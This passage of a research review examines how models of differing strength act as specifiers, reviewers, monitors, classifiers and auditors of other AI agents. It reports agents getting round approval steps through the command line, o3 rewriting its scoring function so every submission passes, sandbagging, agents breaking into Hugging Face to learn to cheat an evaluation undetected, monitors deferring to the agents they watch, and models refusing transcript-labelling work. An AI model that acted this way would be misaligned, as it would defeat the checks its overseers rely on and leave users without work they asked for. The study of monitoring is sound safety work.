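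These results may differ because the hard part of the task falls to different roles. In Liu's pipeline, the manager's plan could contain the whole fix, so the worker only had to type it in. In a web search, it is easy to plan to look for a certain page but hard to find and understand it. If this is right, a strong model helps most in the role that does the difficult thinking, whether or not that role is called "manager". None of the studies tested this directly.

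### Who writes the specification

A decider can also set the standard that the work has to meet. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model set the standard and another do the work, then swapped their roles. The models worked with 96 documents listing who may take part in a clinical trial.

The first model, the Specifier, reads a document and writes its numerical conditions as a formal rule, for example that a patient must be at least 18. The second model, the Implementer, reads the same document separately and writes a program that decides whether a patient qualifies. It can see which quantities the rule uses, such as age or weight, but not the limits the rule sets on them. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then checks whether the program and the rule give the same answer for every possible patient.

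The separate readings are essential. In an earlier version, both models worked from the same list of conditions, so they had no opportunity to disagree. The check succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but the models' agreement was uninformative.

The table shows how often the program matched the rule, and whether mismatches came from a condition one model missed or from contradictory limits. GPT-4.1-nano is the weaker model in the swap.

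| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement (%) | Missed condition (%) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3 | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0 | 27.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3 | 61.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 22.9 | 42.7 |

Swapping the roles changed agreement by almost 39 points, and averages over three runs showed a similar gap (53.9% versus 12.4%). Replacing the weak Specifier with a strong one added only six points when the Implementer was strong, while replacing the weak Implementer with a strong one added 45 when the Specifier was strong. It seems that a weak model can safely set the standard as long as a strong one does the work.

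But two models can agree and both be wrong. Maji had no correct formal rules to compare with, so two models that misread a document in the same way count as a success. The design also seems to penalise a weak Implementer more than a weak Specifier. Suppose a document requires patients to be at least 18, to weigh over 50 kilograms and to have a pulse below 100. If a weak Specifier notices only the age limit, the Implementer's program receives only the patient's age. Even if the Implementer found all three conditions, its program can't use the other two, so it can still agree with the incomplete rule. If the Specifier finds all three and a weak Implementer finds only the age limit, the check fails.

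A weak Specifier's omissions can therefore go unnoticed, while a weak Implementer's omissions show up as disagreement. This probably explains part of the difference between the two arrangements. The weak Implementer covered 44.2% of the quantities in the Specifier's rules, compared with 76.4% for the strong one. Somebody would have to check the rules against the original documents to find out which arrangement produces better programs.

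Greater ability didn't ensure agreement either. The newest pair agreed on only 34.4% of documents and contradicted each other on 42.7%. The instructions may have contributed, since the Specifier had to follow the exact wording while the Implementer had to infer what the doctors intended. Models that follow such instructions more faithfully might disagree more.

In one case, the weak Implementer passed without writing its own conditions. Its program called the Specifier's rule and returned the result. Dafny correctly accepted the program, because its output necessarily matched the rule's. Excluding that case lowers agreement from 14.3% to 13.2%.

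### Who can act alone?

These experiments measure how well a team performs, but not how much power each member has. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures power by identifying which participants (people or models) can together bring about a given outcome.

Take a bank payment. If a case handler can pay a client directly, the case handler alone is enough. If a second employee has to approve the payment, it takes both. Chen and colleagues look for every group that can bring about an outcome and from which no member could drop out. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if the smallest such group containing it has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and 0 if it belongs to no such group. Its authority is the average over all outcomes:

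*a*(*p*) = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*),

where *N* is the number of outcomes and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest necessary group for outcome *x* that includes participant *p*.

They applied this to 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords, in 13 configurations of three coding agents. One of these agents, Google's Gemini CLI, has a permissive mode called Yolo, in which it can bring about 545 of the outcomes alone and another seven with the user's consent. Its score in this mode is therefore (545 + 7/2)/599, or 0.916.

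Gemini CLI can also have another model review the assistant's actions. The same 552 outcomes are still possible, but the assistant can then bring about only 11 of them alone. It needs the reviewer for 534, and both the reviewer and the user for the other seven. The assistant's score falls to (11 + 534/2 + 7/3)/599, or 0.468, and the reviewer gets 0.450.

Adding an agent doesn't always add a check. In Codex, the main assistant can start copies of itself that have the same permissions. In the mode that asks the user for approval, the original's score stays at 0.764, and each copy gets the same score. The copies can act alone, and nobody needs their consent to act.

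A reviewer can also have more power than its title suggests. When a model replaces the user as Codex's approver, it can bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, while the human approver can't bring about any alone. Separating the model that acts from the one that approves is less useful if the approver can act without anyone's approval.

A restriction also doesn't reduce an agent's power if the agent can get around it. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that stops the main agent from using the normal file editor. The agent can still change files from the command line, so Chen and colleagues found that it had exactly the same authority in planning mode as in ordinary mode. Codex sends some deletion commands for approval, but an assistant with an open command-line session could enter the same command there without another check. This let the assistant delete files inside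 the project folder without approval, but the sandbox still blocked it from deleting files outside the folder unless the deletion was approved.

### Is the reviewer's power real?

Chen and colleagues measure formal authority, the right to decide, rather than real control over the outcome, so a reviewer that approved every request would also score 0.450. They acknowledge that they count each reviewer regardless of how independent or careful it is, and they note that people accept most of the permission requests coding agents send them.

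Suppose an assistant requests 100 harmful actions that all need a reviewer's consent. One reviewer would refuse 80 of them, and another would refuse 5. Both have the same formal authority, but the second leaves nearly every decision to the assistant.

The loss of control is likely to be greater if the reviewer is weaker than the assistant and reads its explanation. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, weaker reviewers usually abandoned their own correct answers after reading a stronger model's wrong answer. Similarly, a model reviewing an assistant's actions may accept its confident but false claim that the user has already agreed to a deletion. Researchers could measure this effect by showing the reviewer the same action with an honest explanation, a misleading explanation and no explanation. If the reviewer's verdict changes with the explanation, the assistant has much of the real authority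 over the decision.

Two approvals also provide less protection if the same trick can obtain both. If the reviewer reads the same web page as the assistant and is fooled by the same hidden instructions, it adds no protection against them, even though the formal measure still counts two participants.

Formal power is still worth measuring, because a reviewer's skill makes no difference to actions the assistant can take without review. A developer has to close off ways around the reviewer first and then test how well the reviewer judges the requests it receives.

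### Good criticism without power

A model can also find mistakes but have too little authority to get them fixed. In Yang and colleagues' pipeline, the reviewer's warnings were usually right, but most of its useful critiques didn't change the solver's next answer. The reviewer could send an answer back, but only the solver could rewrite it. In the group discussion, any of the three participants could revise the shared answer, and all three had to approve it.

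The reviewer's criticism led to a corrected answer 5.1% of the time in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. Some of this difference follows from the rules, because a group that needs everyone's approval can't ignore an objection.

The discussion did better mainly because its first submission was right more often, on 78.6% of the 4,181 problems compared with 72.8% for the pipeline. When the first submission was wrong, the second was right 37.2% of the time for the discussion, 37.0% for a single model that retried without a reviewer, and 32.4% for the pipeline.

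The improvement required many more tokens. The discussion used about 617,000 tokens per problem, the pipeline about 400,000, and the single model with retries 48,000. The single model still solved 78.8% of the problems by its last attempt, compared with 89.2% for the discussion and 85.2% for the pipeline. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, accurate criticism still often went unused, but the arrangements ranked differently, so a team's accuracy depends on more than whether it acts on criticism.

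Giving a weaker critic more power could easily make things worse. More than a third of the warnings in the discussion were mistaken, even though every participant was equally capable. If a weak critic can block an answer until the answer is changed, its false alarms will block answers just as its useful warnings do. Whether it should have that power depends on how often it is right when it objects to a stronger model's work.

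### Dividing the judge's work

Designers can divide authority even when all the models are about equally capable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically improves the instructions given to AI models, mostly for reviewing contracts. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third, the auditor, grades the draft. None of the three can apply the change. A coordinating agent applies it only if it passes fixed checks and the auditor approves. The agent then reruns the tests and undoes the change if the score has fallen.

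The fixed checks count edits and search for forbidden phrases. They involve no understanding of contracts, yet they take precedence over the auditor's judgment. Wahi gives them this authority because persuasion can't change their results.

In about 50 rounds, the system rejected or undid 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and the auditor's review but then lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The auditor could read a change but could not determine how it would work in practice. Wahi doesn't say how many changes the auditor approved in total, so its error rate is unknown.

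Fixed rules can fail badly too. An earlier prototype was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it accepted any change that brought the ratings closer to the reference scores. One change deleted all the judge's criteria. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the prototype kept the change.

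Rewriting a judge's criteria had limited success, so Wahi proposes dividing its work among four roles:

- The Examiner lists the facts, such as which errors the code handles and which tests exist, without rating anything.
- The Advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
- The Challenger argues for a lower score. If it finds a serious defect, such as an unhandled failure, and the finding is confirmed, a fixed rule limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5.
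- The Adjudicator checks the Challenger's findings against the Examiner's list, explains its reasoning and then gives the scores.

The score has limits because judges tend to notice a defect and then excuse it. The models decide only whether the defect exists, and the rule sets how much it counts.

Wahi has not tested the design and warns that it needs four model calls instead of one. The debate could also make the Adjudicator more confident without making it more accurate. Another possible weakness is the design's dependence on the Examiner's list. If the Examiner overlooks an unhandled failure, the Adjudicator may have no basis for confirming it, even if the Challenger points it out. The Examiner gives no verdict but could still have the most influence over it, so a developer with only one strong model might do better to use it as the Examiner than as the Adjudicator. Trying the strong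 model in each of the four roles, with weaker models in the other three, would test this.

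## Which models check which inside AI companies?

AI companies use models to monitor their own agents and to screen customers' conversations with their products. Some of these checkers are tiny classifiers, others are as capable as the model they monitor, and a company may run several kinds in sequence. Few of these systems resemble the experiments, in which one weak judge evaluates one strong model.

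### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors the models it uses internally. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. It is meant to detect misaligned or unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to step in before an incident gets worse.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which read the numbers a model computes internally as it works. A standard probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

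*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A probe can't write code, so it is far less capable than the model it monitors. But it doesn't have to interpret a transcript itself, because the internal numbers already encode the stronger model's interpretation. It also takes very little extra compute, since the model computes those numbers anyway.

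Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. But because probes learn from examples, they may miss misconduct that looks different inside the model from anything in their training data.

Layer 1 is a model that OpenAI calls a "reviewer". It is a monitor in the sense used here, since it doesn't rewrite the agent's work. The capability gap matters most directly at this layer, because a model that judges an agent by reading about its work can miss whatever it doesn't understand. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can presumably look for further evidence, for example by opening a file to see whether a change had the effect described in the transcript. Layer 3 is a further automated investigation, after which people take over.

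OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### False alarms

The main reason to stack monitors in layers is that serious misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts and 100 of them contain misconduct. A monitor that catches 98% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 98 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real, even though it classifies 99% of all transcripts correctly. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to check them all.

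If a second monitor with the same error rates reads only the flagged transcripts, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 96 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so roughly half are real. A third independent monitor would miss about two more real cases, leaving 94 true alarms, and reduce the false alarms to about one.

Real monitors won't do this well, because their mistakes aren't independent. If an agent deletes a folder at the user's request, but the request isn't in the transcript, every model that reads the transcript may flag the deletion. If the second monitor wrongly flags 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 remain. A more capable model reading the same text might do no better. This is a good reason to make the next layer an agent that can look for the user's request.

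### What the layers miss

If only flagged transcripts reach the higher layers, nobody learns what the lower layers missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts can reveal this, much as the random audits in Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm do. Such sampling works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones.

In the example, the first monitor leaves two bad transcripts among about 990,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 has only a 2% chance of including either. The company would have to check about 290,000 to have a 50% chance of finding at least one. If a sample of 10,000 contains no bad transcripts, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 in every million unflagged transcripts are bad, which is three times the rate in the original million.

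OpenAI therefore supplements audits of current internal traffic by testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and by red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. In a simulated attack, the testers know how many bad transcripts there are, so they can calculate a detection rate without reading a million ordinary ones. But that rate applies to real misconduct only if the simulations resemble it. Recorded incidents are real, but somebody had to notice them first, so they probably include too few cases that are hard to detect.

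### Small classifiers in front of a large model

AI companies commonly use weaker models to screen customers' requests and a stronger model's answers. Anthropic trains classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples, generated using a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. In one, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, monitors the much larger Claude Opus 4, reading the request and then the answer as Opus generates it.

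A classifier that reads both sides of a conversation was harder to get around than an earlier pair that examined requests and answers separately, but it cost about 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues then added a first-stage model about a third of the size and cost of the second-stage classifier. The smaller model screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the second stage, which is built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Together with other improvements, the new design cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so the extra stage contributed less than a factor of two.

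The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only sends conversations on for a closer look. A false alarm there uses a little extra computing, while one at the second stage leaves a customer with a harmless question unanswered. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first stage to flag nearly everything suspicious.

Even so, the small model accounted for 77% of the system's cost, since it read all the traffic. The final version replaces it with a probe on Claude's internal activity. A single word can produce a misleadingly high score, so in training the researchers average the probe's raw scores over neighbouring tokens. If four successive scores are −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third alone would correspond to a 99% probability of harm, but the average of −1 corresponds to 27%. Flagged conversations go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two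 catch partly different things, so they work better together than alone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the result with the company's first system:

| | First system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing (%) | 23.7 | about 1 |
| Harmless queries refused (%) | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Refusals per million harmless queries | 3,800 | 500 |

The refusal rate for the new system comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the cost is an estimate for Claude Opus 4. Testers who tried to break the new system found one serious weakness in over 1,700 hours.

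These figures are much better than most results for weak verifiers, probably because the question is much narrower. It is easier to judge whether a conversation gives detailed help with a nerve agent than whether 2,000 lines of code contain a subtle fault, and the classifiers train on many examples of the easier question. The 1% overhead is also not comparable with the 20% for OpenAI's monitoring, which has to look for many kinds of misconduct in long runs by agents.

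A classifier protects only the traffic it screens. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

### Frontier models as monitors

The models that monitor agents are often no weaker than the agents. According to UK AISI, one frontier agent typically monitors another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The post, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, adds that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents that companies use internally.

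AI companies have good reasons to use a strong model as a monitor. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of the mistakes that stronger generators make. A monitor that can't understand an agent's code also can't tell sabotage from a clever shortcut. UK AISI finds that recent models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes a weak monitor riskier. A company's newest model is often the only one capable enough to follow what its newest agents do. Using a model from another company might reduce the mistakes that the monitor and agent share, but would presumably mean sending confidential code and transcripts to a competitor.

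However, a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots and any hidden aims. This is the main argument for using an older or smaller model that developers have more reason to trust.

Using such a model may not save money. Older models aren't always cheaper. GPT-4, for example, cost more per token than GPT-5 does. Small versions of a new model usually are cheaper, but developers often train them to imitate the large one, so they could pick up its faults.

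monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that developers defend separate claims about their monitors, which outside evaluators working inside the company would then test. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the models, another that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and another that the monitors can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Keeping the claims apart is useful, because switching to a stronger monitor may support the claim about detection while weakening the one about trust. Coverage also limits everything else. A monitor that catches 98% of misconduct but sees only 90% of the traffic catches 88% overall, if misconduct is equally common in the part it doesn't see.

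The right choice of model also depends on whether the monitor has to act immediately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes, code review and blocking classifiers. A company can use a large, slow model to read transcripts afterwards, but a blocking classifier delays every action it checks, which favours a small, fast model. Some blocking measures, such as sandboxes, don't need a model's judgement.

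### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse by customers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

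When Claude assesses its own conversation, there is no capability gap between the monitor and the model it monitors, and the assessment improves whenever the model does. It also takes little extra compute, because Claude still has its earlier computations in memory and has to write only a few more words. A separate monitor of the same size would have to process the whole conversation again.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so if Claude flags a harmful conversation that the classifier missed, the comparison may count Claude's flag as a false alarm. This matters because Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.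 A 1% false-positive rate would also mean about 10,000 wrong flags for every million harmless conversations, which is presumably why each assessment includes a priority score.

O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that whatever persuaded Claude to help could also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate filter can't understand a complicated conversation, but it hasn't taken part in it and so hasn't been persuaded. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-checks and fixed controls that the model can't get around by arguing. Anthropic already treats self-assessment as one layer among several, and has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

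### How reliable are AI auditors?

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well models audit agents' transcripts. They used METR transcripts in which people had labelled the misconduct, and kept METR's original instructions as closely as possible. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The auditors looked for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 was asked to solve a programming problem but instead changed the function that scored its work, so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that it would get 100%. Every auditor caught this case, but other cases were harder to catch.

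| Misconduct | Caught by the strongest auditors at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | About 80% |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking cases and 71% to 81% of sandbagging cases. In most of the sandbagging cases, METR had told models to do badly on purpose and then removed those instructions from the transcripts, so a model that sandbags without being told to might leave different traces.

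The study also provides little evidence about how well weak models monitor strong agents. METR labelled the transcripts in October 2025, so several of the auditors were about a year newer than the agents they judged. The most capable model is not always available as an auditor. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, although Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with different instructions.

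When misconduct is rare, an auditor with a 5% false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor that catches 98% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts would produce that ratio if about one transcript in 30 contained misconduct. If only one in 10,000 did, as in the earlier example, the same auditor would raise about 510 false alarms for each real one.

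Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't yet suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second conclusion holds when misconduct is fairly common, because anyone who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them, as Jain and colleagues did with their judges.

When misconduct is rare, a small mistake about the monitor's false-positive rate makes the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 bad ones, if the false-positive rate is really 1.1% but the company believes it is 1%, the monitor flags about 11,100 transcripts and the company calculates that about 1,130 are bad, more than eleven times the true number. To avoid this, the company would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

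### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Investigators now also depend on AI models to read their material, because there is too much for people to get through. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. METR carried out an independent investigation.

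The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts alone would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents and spent about $400,000 on them. OpenAI had to raise METR's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

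METR warned that the AI models it used to read transcripts were often unreliable, might have made errors that nobody caught, and had probably influenced its investigators' own impressions. The investigators also had no protection against models that deliberately deceived them. Hall and Thompson quote METR's observation that one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This resembles the anchoring that Zhang and Shrestha found in models that review answers. It could be worse when the reader and the agent come from the same company, as they did here, and Hall and Thompson have begun to study that possibility.

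People can still check part of what such readers report. If an AI reader finds misconduct, it can quote the passage, and an investigator can look it up in a few minutes. But if it reports that a transcript contains nothing important, the investigator has to reread the whole transcript to be sure.
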